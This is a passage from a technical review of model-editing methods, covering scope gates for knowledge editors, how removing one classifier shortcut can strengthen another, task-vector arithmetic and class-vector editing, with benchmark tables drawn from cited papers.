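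The perfect router had no advantage over the fixed rule because every query was about an edited fact and only the new answer counted as correct. A gate that withholds edits can only lose points on such a test. To check this explanation, Singh removed the relevant edit from the store for a random half of the queries. The router's advantage rose from 0 to 4.2 percentage points, and ignoring the edits became the only successful action on 52 queries. Almost all of the advantage came from the half with missing edits, where it was 7.85 points, compared with 0.25 in the other half. As Singh acknowledges, deleting an edit is an artificial way to make a negative example. The result confirms why the original advantage was zero, but it doesn't measure how useful a gate would be in practice, which depends on how often users ask about things nobody has edited.

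Singh's broader claim that current benchmarks cannot measure the scope decision at all is too strong. Mitchell and colleagues had tested hard out-of-scope questions in 2022. CounterFact, one of Singh's three datasets, also includes "neighbourhood" prompts, whose answers an edit should not change. The 1,689 queries do not include these prompts, but Singh reports in an appendix that INLAY scored 82.6 per cent on them with one model.

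Singh's own experiment with multi-step questions also shows the value of leaving the model alone when no stored edit applies. Most of these questions combine one edited fact with one or two ordinary ones. The first version of the system looked for a stored edit at every step and gave up if it found none, and it answered 5.0 per cent of the questions correctly. Letting the model use its own knowledge at those steps raised accuracy to 47.5 per cent.

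As part of their test in *When to Write and When to Suppress*, Zhang and Huang (2026) compared several gates on prompts that should receive no edit. The table gives the percentage of these prompts for which each gate correctly withheld the edit. A dash means they did not report that combination.

| Gate fires when | CounterFact | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| the edited subject's name appears | 98.0 | 0.0 |
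| the name appears and the relation words overlap | – | 91.0 |
| a small trained network finds a match | 98.5 | – |
| the sentence embeddings are similar | 49.0 | 90.0 |

The ranking reverses because the two datasets contain different kinds of near miss. In CounterFact, the near misses are about the same sort of fact for other subjects, so checking the name is enough, while the sentence embeddings are too similar to tell apart. In ZsRE, the near misses often name the edited subject but are about something else, and a name check always wrongly applies the correction to those. Zhang and Huang used validation data to pick the best gate for each benchmark, but an engineer whose users ask both kinds of question needs one gate that handles both.

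When the gate stays closed, their editor also switches on a second set of small added weights, trained to favour the original answer. With these weights, one model favoured the protected answer on 91.9 per cent of CounterFact prompts outside the scope, up from 87.9 per cent before any editing. An owner may welcome this improvement, but it is a side effect under the strict definition of locality.

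### Same subject, another relation

RippleEdits, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether an edit changes the facts it should and leaves the others alone. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of changing who the musician Prince's sibling is. The answer to a question about the sibling's profession should then be the new sibling's profession. The edit should also apply to questions that use Prince's full name or call him the founder of Paisley Park Records. Other facts about Prince should stay the same. A gate that checks only for Prince's name cannot distinguish the facts that should change from those that shouldn't, and one that checks only for the original wording would miss most of the consequences.

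Singh compared editors on 100 of these edits, using the same subjects for every editor. The simplest alternative retrieved the new fact and put it in the prompt. The others included ROME (Meng and colleagues' rank-one method) and AlphaEdit (a later method designed to change weights without disturbing knowledge that should be preserved). Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about the edit's consequences, then the percentage for questions about facts that should not change.

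| Method | GPT-J-6B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.6 / 17.0 | 4.3 / 37.2 |
| New fact in the prompt | 45.7 / 27.6 | 45.3 / 40.8 |
| WISE | 47.7 / 7.3 | 5.1 / 32.5 |
| INLAY | 31.3 / 5.1 | 34.6 / 17.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 17.0 / 8.2 | 20.6 / 9.3 |
| ROME | 16.6 / 6.3 | 16.5 / 10.7 |

Putting the fact in the prompt gave the best overall score on both models, 39.6 and 43.8 per cent. A model given "Prince's sibling is X" in its prompt can use it to work out X's occupation, whereas INLAY outputs a stored answer that the model can't reason from. WISE did slightly better on consequences in GPT-J but damaged more of the other facts. Its scores are also harder to compare because it accumulated edits during the test, while the other editors started afresh each time.

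The second number in each cell measures accuracy on questions outside the edit's scope, so it depends on the model's original accuracy as well as on locality. An unedited model has perfect locality, but it scores only 17.0 and 37.2 per cent because it often answers incorrectly. Putting the new fact in the prompt raised these scores above the unedited model's, so it must have changed some answers to these questions, often for the better. The drop to 5.1 per cent with INLAY is still a clear sign of harm.

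INLAY did poorly on queries with the same subject as an edit but a different relation. In a separate test, its gate fired on 96.7 per cent of the queries it should have rejected. With an added check on the relation, it still fired on 66.7 per cent. Singh then found that a bug had left the check switched off in the RippleEdits comparison. Fixing the bug raised INLAY's overall scores by only 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points.

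A better-trained gate may do much better on such queries. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes a system that retrieves several stored facts and uses a language model to read each one with the query and judge whether it is relevant. The system adds the relevant facts to the prompt and lowers the probability of the outdated answer's first word. If no fact is relevant, the unedited model answers. On RippleEdits data, the system kept 99.8 per cent of the answers that should not change and gave the new answer to 96.3 per cent of reworded questions.

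RECIPE, an earlier editor that also learns when to apply an edit, kept 97.5 per cent of such answers on ZsRE but only 56.8 per cent on RippleEdits. Jung and colleagues attribute such drops to test data that differs from the training data. A learned gate therefore depends heavily on the negative examples used to train it.

Their selector can also pass more than one fact to the model, so two edits can apply to the same query. In principle, this removes the limitation that Murty and colleagues illustrate with caviar. Their three reported measures each test one edited fact at a time, so they do not test how well the model combines two.

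### Errors that move into the gate

Storing each edit in its own entry outside the model prevents a new edit from damaging the stored content of an old one, provided that adding an entry changes no other. SERAC and INLAY store edits this way, whereas repeated rank-one updates can ruin a language model. Deleting an entry removes its edit and leaves no trace in the weights. GRACE and WISE protect old edits less fully, because GRACE adjusts the radii of old entries and WISE merges edits into one matrix.

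The remaining errors come from the gate, which can fail to apply a correction where it is needed or apply one where it does not belong. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, measured the trade-off between these two errors in VICE, an editor for models that answer questions about images. VICE stores edits outside the model, finds the one most similar to a new image and question, and adds that edit to the prompt if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

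| Threshold | Edit takes effect on related images | Answers to unrelated image questions unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 98.4 | 75.0 |
| 0.65 | 96.9 | 97.2 |

Raising the threshold further, to 0.85, reduced the first figure to 65.3 per cent. The good result at 0.65 depends on a small network that the researchers trained to separate queries inside an edit's scope from those outside it. Without this network, unrelated queries were sometimes as similar to a stored edit as related ones.

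More edits also mean more opportunities for a false match. If each stored edit had a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching an unrelated query, independently of the others, 1,000 edits would produce a false match on about 9.5 per cent of such queries (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), and 10,000 edits on about 63 per cent. In VICE without the trained network, locality on image questions fell from 85 per cent with one stored edit to 76 per cent with 1,000. With the network, it fell only from 99 to 98 per cent. Without the network, the first edit accounted for more of the errors than the other 999 combined, probably because each test question resembled its own edit without falling within its scope, and bore little resemblance to the rest.

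A gate can also respond to the wrong part of the input. The same researchers tested this by making 500 edits to correct a model's answers about whether a bird is a land bird or a water bird. They then showed the model other photographs of the same species, some with land in the background and some with water. Unlike the snow edit, which should apply only with certain surroundings, these edits should apply whatever the background. Both kinds require the editor to separate the object from the scene.

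After fine-tuning, the model was right on 85.2 per cent of the new photographs overall but only 60.9 per cent of those showing water birds against water. LiveEdit, which adjusts the model's internal activations, scored 83.8 per cent overall and 67.7 per cent on land birds against water. VICE stores a written summary of each edited image that separates the relevant evidence from the background, and supplies this summary along with the correction. It scored 93.4 per cent overall and 88.7 per cent in its worst group.

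However, VICE's accuracy fell to 89.0 per cent when the researchers masked the background and left only the bird, while LiveEdit's rose to 92.4. VICE's gate compares features of the whole photograph, so removing the background may have made some birds harder to match to their edits. But masking also makes a photograph look unnatural, so the fall could just as easily have come from how the model processed the image.

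## Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

A classifier's answer depends on the balance of all the evidence in a photograph, so an edit that applies to exactly the right inputs can still cause errors through a rule it didn't change. The clearest data on this effect are about shortcuts, which are prediction rules that work on the training data for the wrong reason. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested classifiers that had learned several shortcuts and found that methods for weakening one often increased the errors caused by another.

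### Cars, backgrounds and fire hydrants

UrbanCars is a dataset built to control two shortcuts precisely. Each picture shows a car in the centre, a background and a smaller object on the right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as vans and pickup trucks. The backgrounds are also either urban (alleys and crosswalks) or country (forest and field roads), as are the objects (fire hydrants and stop signs, or cows and horses).

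In the training set, the background and the object each match the car 95 per cent of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25 per cent of pictures, only one in 9.5 per cent and neither in 0.25 per cent. The test set contains every combination equally often.

With standard training, a ResNet-50 scored 97.6 per cent on the usual mixture of pictures. Accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was mismatched and by 11.2 when only the object was. When both were mismatched, it fell by 69.2 points, to 28.4 per cent, far more than the two single drops combined. A matching object hides most of the harm of a mismatched background, and vice versa.

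The table compares this with several methods for reducing shortcuts. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another. JTT trains a first network for one or two passes over the data, then trains a second network with the pictures the first one got wrong repeated many times. EIIL also uses an early network's errors to estimate which pictures go against a shortcut. GroupDRO and SUBG need labels for the shortcuts. GroupDRO gives more weight to the labelled groups with the highest error, while SUBG trains on equal numbers of pictures from each group. The last three columns give the change in accuracy from the usual mixture, in percentage points.

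| Method | Usual mixture | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| JTT, one epoch | 95.9 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, two epochs | 94.6 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL, one epoch | 95.5 | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, two epochs | 95.5 | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
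| GroupDRO, background labels | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO, both labels | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| SUBG, background labels | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| SUBG, object labels | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| SUBG, both labels | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Every method given labels for only one shortcut did worse on the other. Providing labels for both solved this, but it left SUBG with very few pictures to train on, because only ten pictures in each class have both cues mismatched.

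Which shortcut JTT and EIIL strengthened depended on how long the first network trained. After one epoch, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6 per cent of pictures and the object in 60.6 per cent, so its mistakes were mostly on pictures with mismatched backgrounds. After two epochs, its answers matched each cue about 71 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that networks learn shortcuts at different times, so no single early network reveals them all. This explains the one-epoch results better than the two-epoch results, because the two cues had about equal influence after two epochs.

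JTT's increase in the object gap, from 11.2 to 13.3 points, is too small to be meaningful. *Sebra* (2025), which presents another method for reducing shortcuts, reprints some of these results with a spread of 5.1 points for standard training's object gap and 4.3 for JTT's, both well above the 2.1-point increase. The increases for EIIL and for the methods with one set of labels are much too large to be explained by this spread.

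### The watermark on cardboard boxes

UrbanCars is artificial, but Li and colleagues found an unplanned shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs in the "carton" class (cardboard boxes) have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has a watermark, and a ResNet-50 classifies only 48 per cent of them correctly, compared with 76 per cent across all classes.

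To measure the shortcut, they put a transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated three times, on every validation image. The ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across the models they tested, overall accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average. Even CLIP, used without further training, was 12 points more accurate on cartons with the watermark. This gain amounts to only six photographs, since each class has 50, but similar carton pictures appear in a large collection used to train one version of CLIP.

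They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images altered to weaken one shortcut at a time. Repainting the training images in other textures reduced the accuracy lost on images with altered textures from 69.4 to 64.0 points, but increased the watermark's boost to carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points. Replacing backgrounds also increased this boost. Both alterations leave the watermark visible, so it remains a reliable cue while others become less reliable.

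This is weaker evidence than UrbanCars provides. The six extra points correspond to three photographs. Across all classes, replacing backgrounds slightly reduced the watermark's effect on accuracy, from 25.4 to 25.0 points. Li and colleagues count any result worse than standard training as amplification, however small the difference.

### An ensemble of last layers

Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, starts from a list of known shortcuts and a way to alter each one. For UrbanCars, they swapped in the background or the object from a picture of the other class. One shared network extracts the features, and a separate last layer learns from each kind of picture: original, background swapped and object swapped. Another small classifier learns to recognise which kind of alteration a picture has undergone. For a new picture x, the combined score is

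Σ_d P(d | x) × s_d(x),

where s_d(x) is the score from the last layer trained on alteration d, and P(d | x) is the estimated probability that x shows that kind of shift. This is a soft gate. A watermarked photograph, for example, should get its answer mostly from the layer that learned from watermarked images.

Separate layers help because one alteration can work against another, as when repainting an image leaves its watermark visible. On ImageNet, the ensemble improved on standard training for all three shortcuts that Li and colleagues studied. The watermark reduced accuracy by 6.2 points instead of 25.4, and altered textures reduced it by 61.0 instead of 69.4. When they averaged the last layers equally instead of using the shift classifier, the watermark reduced accuracy by 17.8 points, which suggests that much of the protection depends on that classifier.

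On UrbanCars, the ensemble reduced all three gaps to less than six points. But training only the last layers, with the shared network frozen, still left a gap of 43.3 points when both cues were mismatched. The method does not address shortcuts that the engineer has not listed, and it may strengthen one of them.

### Lost support and added weight

A single output layer is enough to show how two rules interact. Let the car, background and object each enter the layer as +1 if it looks urban and −1 if it looks country. The layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. The sum is the log-odds of "urban", which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "urban" to that of "country", so the layer outputs "urban" if the sum is positive.

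Suppose the car's shape indicates the right class 88 per cent of the time, or about 2 in log-odds, and the background does so 95 per cent of the time, or about 3. If an object always agrees with the background in training, it adds no further evidence. Any two weights for the object and background that add up to 3 then fit the data equally well, and a slight penalty on large weights makes each 1.5. Deleting the object and refitting the layer raises the background's weight to 3. A fixed edit sets the object's weight to zero without refitting, so the background's weight stays at 1.5.

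If the background and the object are instead independent within each class, as in UrbanCars, each has a weight of 3. Deleting the object then leaves the background's weight at 3, with or without refitting. The table gives scores for an urban car, so a positive score is correct.

| Training data and change | Weights: car, background, object | Only background misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
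| Cues always agree: original | 2, 1.5, 1.5 | 2 | −1 |
| Cues always agree: fixed edit | 2, 1.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cues always agree: refit | 2, 3, 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Cues independent: original | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | −4 |
| Cues independent: fixed edit or refit | 2, 3, 0 | −1 | −1 |

When the cues always agree, refitting doubles the background's weight and produces a new error. The fixed edit avoids that error and also corrects the picture in which both cues mislead. But the layer now follows the car's shape in every case, and accuracy on the training mixture falls from 95 to 88 per cent.

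When the cues are independent, no weight increases, but the model's answer for the picture where only the background is misleading still changes from right to wrong. The object had been adding 3 in favour of the right answer, which offset the background, and the edit removed that support. This differs from interference between edits to similar keys, because the object and the background are separate inputs and changing one weight leaves the others unchanged.

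Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, showed mathematically that removing one cue can increase the weight on another in linear regression with more features than training examples. In one of their examples, removing one of two correlated cues raises the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1. They also trained small networks to detect lipstick in photographs of celebrities. Removing hair colour as an input made the network slightly more sensitive to whether the person wore earrings. When they chose the worst earrings label for each photograph, the network's accuracy was 68.5 per cent with hair colour and 66.7 per cent without it.

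*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves the result for independent cues. With unlimited data, logistic regression gives each cue a weight that does not depend on which other cues are present. Removing a cue can therefore cause errors on some combinations only by taking away that cue's support for the correct answer. The paper also proves that, in this model, removing more cues never reduces accuracy on the worst combination. In the table, removing one cue raises the score with both cues misleading from −4 to −1, and removing the background too would raise it to 2.

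This suggests another reading of the UrbanCars results. After SUBG training with background labels, a mismatched object lowered accuracy by 36.4 points when the background matched and by 35.8 when it didn't. The network therefore made almost no use of the background, which could no longer counteract a misleading object. Li and colleagues interpret the wider object gap as greater reliance on the object, but losing the background cue could widen the gap even if the network gave the object no more weight than before. The GroupDRO results with background labels fit this explanation less well, because that network still lost far more accuracy when both cues were mismatched.

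Edits such as the one that treats snow as road change one layer and refit nothing, so they cannot cause the rest of the network to learn a different shortcut. They can, however, remove evidence that was offsetting an existing one. This is an inference from the linear case. The methods that Li and colleagues and Alavi tested all train at least some of the weights, so their experiments do not show how often a fixed edit to a deep network causes errors this way.

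### Does the effect still appear?

Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars and reran many of the same methods. Standard training lost 8.3 points with a mismatched background and 10.1 with a mismatched object. JTT reduced the background gap to 1.2 but widened the object gap to 16.4. EIIL, which had more than doubled the object gap in the 2023 study, left it unchanged at 10.1. The effect therefore depends on training details as well as the method.

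*Sebra* reports gaps of 6.5 points for the background and 7.8 for the object, both smaller than with standard training. But in Alavi's rerun, the object gap was 14.8 points, larger than with standard training. That gap varied by 8.0 points between runs, and there were only three runs, so this is weak evidence that the method strengthens the object shortcut.

*VB-Mitigator* (2025), a framework for comparing such methods, finds that GroupDRO and two others do poorly on UrbanCars and attributes this to their design for a single bias. It compares them by accuracy on the worst group, which cannot show whether one gap widened as another narrowed. *MiMu* (2025), a method for handling several shortcuts in transformers, still lists the interaction between shortcuts as an open problem.

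Alavi's controlled tests provide better evidence that the effect persists. One test used photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with a watermark as a second cue. Randomising the background during training lowered accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent, and randomising the watermark lowered accuracy where only the background was misleading from 91.9 to 86.2 per cent. Yet accuracy on the worst combination rose from 66.5 per cent to 93.4 with the background randomised, 85.8 with the watermark randomised and 98.2 with both.

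The losses were much larger on pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial cues added. When Alavi randomised a cue that had pointed to the right class while another still pointed to the wrong one, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. An engineer who makes several edits one at a time may therefore see errors after the first edit that disappear after the last. Testing each cue separately would miss some of these errors, because four cues that can each point to the right or wrong class give 16 combinations for every class.

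Having many shortcuts also makes them harder to find. In a version with eight cues, randomising any one of them rarely changed a prediction, because the other seven still supported the same answer. A search based on changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs. A search that instead measured how far the score moved found all eight.

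## Adding vectors for tasks and classes

Ideally, each of several edits to a model would work as if the others were absent. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, tried to achieve this by addition. They fine-tuned a model with pretrained weights θ₀ on a task t to get new weights θₜ, and called the difference τₜ = θₜ − θ₀ the task vector. The edited model has the weights θ₀ + λτₜ, where λ sets the strength of the edit. A negative λ makes the model worse at the task, and adding several task vectors produces one model for all the tasks. The edited model is no larger than the original and takes no more compute to run.

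The tests used CLIP and eight image datasets, including handwritten digits, house numbers, traffic signs, satellite images and textures. Models made by adding two vectors kept an average of 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned models, and the best model made from all eight kept 91.2 per cent. Subtracting a task's vector from the largest CLIP model cut average accuracy on that task from 64.8 to 19.0 per cent and accuracy on ImageNet from 75.5 to 72.9 per cent. A random vector of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy just as much, but average accuracy on the unwanted task fell only to 60.9 per cent. The direction of the task vector therefore determines what the model forgets, but any change of that size would lower ImageNet accuracy by about the same amount.

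### One condition for both open questions

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, state when such additions are safe. Let Dₜ be the set of inputs that belong to task t, and assume that no input belongs to two tasks. A model has weight disentanglement if, for a range of strengths α₁, …, α_T,

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) for x in Dₜ, and = f(x; θ₀) for x in none of the sets.

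With a single vector, the condition requires the edit to leave the model's outputs unchanged on every input outside D₁. This is the first open question, how to restrict an edit to one context, with D₁ as the context. With several vectors, the condition also requires that only τₜ affect the outputs on inputs in Dₜ. This is the second open question, how to make several edits without them interfering with each other.

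The formula does not require the edits to be useful, since vectors of zeros satisfy it. It applies only when the sets do not overlap, so it does not cover an image that needs two edits at once, such as the van in the snow with an "iPod" label on its door.

The sets in the experiments are also whole datasets, which are much easier to tell apart than snow on a road and snow on a ski slope. In these benchmarks, the model classifies each image using only the classes in that image's dataset, so it never has to distinguish a digit from a texture.

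### How nearly CLIP meets the condition

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure departures from the condition by adding two task vectors to a model and counting how often its prediction for an image differs from the one it makes with only the vector for that image's task. For CLIP, this error was small near the pretrained weights and grew when the strengths exceeded 1.

They also tested a linearised network, which replaces the original function by its first-order approximation around θ₀:

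f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀).

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. In this network, the effects of several vectors add up exactly, and the condition becomes τⱼ · ∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for every input x outside Dⱼ. The dot product plays the same role as overlap in a rank-one update. Linearising rules out any extra effect that appears only when two vectors are present together, but it does not make the dot product zero, so one vector can still affect another task's images.

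The table shows the results of adding all eight vectors. The first number in each cell is average accuracy in per cent, and the second is normalised accuracy, which compares the combined model with the separate fine-tuned ones.

| Model | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no vectors | 48.4 / – | 64.4 / – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 / 76.5 | 85.1 / 88.8 |
| Ordinary vectors in a linearised network | 57.1 / 81.9 | 75.2 / 90.0 |
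| Fine-tuning the linearised network itself | 76.5 / 85.4 | 88.5 / 93.5 |

Using ordinary vectors in a linearised network reduced interference but made the model worse at every task, because the vectors had been trained for a different function. Training the linearised network from the start recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also made subtracting a vector better at removing an unwanted task. On the smaller model, subtraction cut accuracy on that task to 10.9 per cent, compared with 24.0 per cent when the vector came from ordinary fine-tuning.

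ImageNet accuracy fell from 63.4 to about 61 per cent in both cases. The researchers chose the strongest subtraction that kept at least 95 per cent of the original ImageNet accuracy, so this drop is not an independent measure of locality. The benchmark sets the permitted side effect in advance and compares how much forgetting can be achieved within that limit.

Weight disentanglement seems to come from pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned randomly initialised networks instead, the separate models averaged 48.5 per cent accuracy, but adding their vectors gave a model with 5.5 per cent accuracy, about the same as an untrained one. How pretraining produces weight disentanglement was still an open question in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025).

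### What predicts interference

Ilharco and colleagues found that most task vectors were nearly at right angles to one another. The main exceptions were the vectors for handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, which all involve reading digits. This suggests an easy test, which is to compare the directions of two vectors before adding them.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, try to produce such vectors. They argue that tasks interfere when they use the same internal features, and they add a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight change towards right angles with one another. On ViT-L/14, this raised the combined model's accuracy from 84.1 to 88.2 per cent and its normalised accuracy, which is measured relative to the separate models, from 89.2 to 100.1 per cent. They interpret the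 second result as showing almost no interference. But these figures imply that the separate models averaged about 94 per cent without the penalty and about 88 with it. The penalty therefore seems to have made each model worse at its own task, which accounts for part of the rise in normalised accuracy.

The angle between two vectors is also a poor predictor of how much accuracy is lost by adding them. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, added one task's vector at reduced strength to a model already fine-tuned on another. Across 30 such pairs, the loss of accuracy had a correlation of only 0.12 with the cosine similarity of the two vectors, but 0.75 with a forecast from the gradient of the model that received the vector.

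The same forecast was almost useless when made from the gradient at the pretrained weights. Its predicted direction of change in the outputs had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the actual change, compared with 0.95 when the forecast used the gradient at the receiving model. Most of this difference arose in the first few dozen steps of fine-tuning. The effect of an edit thus depends on which edits the model already contains. This also weakens arguments that rely on the gradient at the pretrained weights, such as Liu and colleagues' proof, unless the engineer trains a linearised network. Hidekel and Raviv found that such training lowered average single-task accuracy from 93.8 to 87.5 per cent on their six tasks.

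*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites contrary evidence from an experiment in which making task vectors more similar, while keeping each one's own performance fixed, ruined the combined model. The two findings are compatible if high similarity does harm but small differences in similarity among nearly orthogonal vectors barely predict which pairs will interfere.

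Adding more tasks makes interference worse. With one of the stronger methods for combining vectors, Hidekel and Raviv's models averaged 84.2 per cent on eight tasks, 79.4 on 14 and 73.4 on 20. Adjusting the strength of each vector, using unlabelled images and the predictions of the separate models, raised these figures to 86.1, 82.4 and 79.3. The larger sets contain different tasks, so part of the decline may reflect the difficulty of those tasks.

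Interference can also depend on the prompt. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) added pairs of vectors to language models and measured how far the change in outputs differed from the sum of the two separate effects, as a share of the total change. On programming prompts, this share was 6.0 percentage points higher for the code and safety pair than for the code and maths pair, but on maths prompts the difference was 0.1 points.

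With a public set of programming prompts, the difference was 6.9 points. It fell to 0.3 when the researchers put the same prompts in the template used for fine-tuning, but was 12.5 in a chat template not used in fine-tuning. They attribute the drop to the training template increasing the total change, which makes the interaction a smaller share of it. An engineer who tests a combined model only in the training format could therefore miss interference that users will encounter. The researchers' measure is more lenient than weight disentanglement, because a safety vector can change the answers to programming prompts and still score zero if the two effects simply add.

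### Class vectors

A task vector covers a whole dataset, which is too coarse for changing how a classifier treats buses. Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, define a similar vector for a single class, in the space of representations instead of weights. Let m(c; θ) be the average last-layer representation of the images in class c, just before the final layer that scores the classes. The class vector is

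κ_c = m(c; θ_ft) − m(c; θ₀),

where θ_ft are the weights after fine-tuning. It is the distance and direction that fine-tuning moved the average image of the class. To make the classifier forget class c, the engineer uses the edit vector z = −1.5κ_c. To make it treat class c as class d, the engineer uses z = κ_d − κ_c.

Kim and Do apply z in two ways. The first needs no training. For each image, the program computes the representation r and its cosine similarity to the average of the class being edited. If the similarity exceeds a threshold (0.5 by default), the final layer receives r + z, with the same z for every image. Otherwise it receives r.

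The second way builds the edit into the weights. The engineer adds z to the average representation of one or a few reference images, then trains a small part of the network to move the representations of class c images to this target. For forgetting, this part is a single normalisation layer with about 1,500 weights. The edited model needs no gate, but the training loss includes only images of class c, so it doesn't penalise changes to other classes. The target is also the same for every image in the class, so training pulls a bus in snow and a bus on a dry road towards the same representation.

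Kim and Do prove that infinitely many small weight changes can produce a desired shift in an input's representation. They solve the equations for one input, with far more adjustable weights than numbers in the representation. Every other image whose representation should stay the same adds more equations, which the proof does not include.

### Why moving one class might spare the others

The argument for independence relies on neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in the training of classifiers. The representations of each class cluster tightly around their mean, and the class means spread out as evenly as possible. With k classes, the mean of class c is μ + u_c, where μ is the overall mean. The vectors u_c have equal length and sum to zero, and any two have a cosine similarity of −1/(k − 1).

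Kim and Do assume that the pretrained model puts all the class averages in nearly the same place and that fine-tuning hardly moves the overall mean. Under these assumptions, κ_c is approximately u_c. If μ is also orthogonal to all the u vectors, the cosine similarity between κ_c and another class's average has an absolute value of at most 1/(k − 1). This bound is 0.11 for ten classes and 0.02 for 45. With two classes the absolute value can reach 1, because the two class vectors point in opposite directions, so moving away from one class means moving towards the other.

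Their evidence for the even spread is partly circular, because any k vectors of equal length that sum to zero have an average cosine similarity of −1/(k − 1), however they are arranged. On five datasets, the cosine similarity between centred class averages was −0.02 or −0.10, almost exactly the predicted value, but an uneven spread can give the same result. For example, if four classes have u₁ = u₂ = (1, 0) and u₃ = u₄ = (−1, 0), the average over all pairs is −1/3, as predicted, although the first two classes are identical. Kim and Do's chart of individual classes, which shows nearly orthogonal averages after fine-tuning, is better support.

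Near-orthogonality also limits the side effects of some edits more than others. Suppose neural collapse is perfect, the u vectors have length one, and the final layer scores each class by the dot product of its u vector with the representation. Adding −1.5u_c to every image's representation lowers the score of class c by 1.5 and raises every other score by 1.5/(k − 1). The ranking of the other classes does not change, so forgetting class c doesn't require a gate. This fits Kim and Do's finding that forgetting worked equally well with thresholds from 0 to 0.5.

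Redirecting class c to class d can affect other classes. If the engineer adds u_d − u_c to every image, an image of a third class e keeps its score of 1 for e, but its score for d rises from −1/(k − 1) to 1. The image then sits exactly on the boundary between e and d. To prevent this, the engineer has to use the gate or train on class c alone.

### Forgetting a class

Kim and Do tested forgetting on five datasets with CLIP ViT-B/16. They removed each of the first five classes in turn and averaged the results. Each cell shows percentage accuracy on the forgotten class, then on the remaining classes.

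| Dataset | Before the edit | Shift behind a gate | Shift trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.9 / 99.8 | 0.0 / 99.7 | 0.0 / 96.2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 99.9 / 99.8 | 0.0 / 99.5 | 0.0 / 99.7 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 99.6 / 99.2 | 0.0 / 98.6 | 0.0 / 93.4 |
| RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | 99.3 / 96.8 | 28.2 / 94.6 | 10.0 / 90.7 |
| DTD (textures) | 73.5 / 82.3 | 13.5 / 78.1 | 15.2 / 72.9 |

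Training the network to get the class wrong also removed it, but cut accuracy on the other classes to 43.4 per cent on MNIST and 2.5 per cent on RESISC45. Subtracting a task vector was no better, leaving 8.8 per cent accuracy on the remaining MNIST digits. This is unsurprising, since the vector contains everything the model learned about all ten digits.

The trained version is less reliable than it appears from the table. On the smaller ViT-B/32, forgetting one class of aerial scenes (RESISC45) reduced accuracy on the other classes from 96.1 to 65.4 per cent. On traffic signs, raising the learning rate from 0.0002 to 0.0005 reduced accuracy on the other classes from 96.2 to 60.3 per cent. Changing the loss function gave complete forgetting on RESISC45, with 94.5 per cent accuracy on the other classes. These differences come from the training procedure, since the class vectors were the same.

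A likely reason aerial scenes and textures were harder is that individual images lie far from their class average. The angles between class averages do not explain the difficulty, because their average cosine similarity was closer to zero than that of the digits. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) found that, in pretrained representations, the images of a class vary along the directions of rival classes' averages. Removing only this alignment raised accuracy to almost 100 per cent, while removing the overlap between the averages had a smaller effect. If the representation of an airport photograph lies partly in the direction of the "runway" average, it could stay outside the gate for "airport" or end up in the wrong place after the shift, even if the two averages were at right angles. Kim and Do acknowledge that their method may fail when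 classes vary widely, labels are noisy or some classes are rare.

### Snow and misleading text

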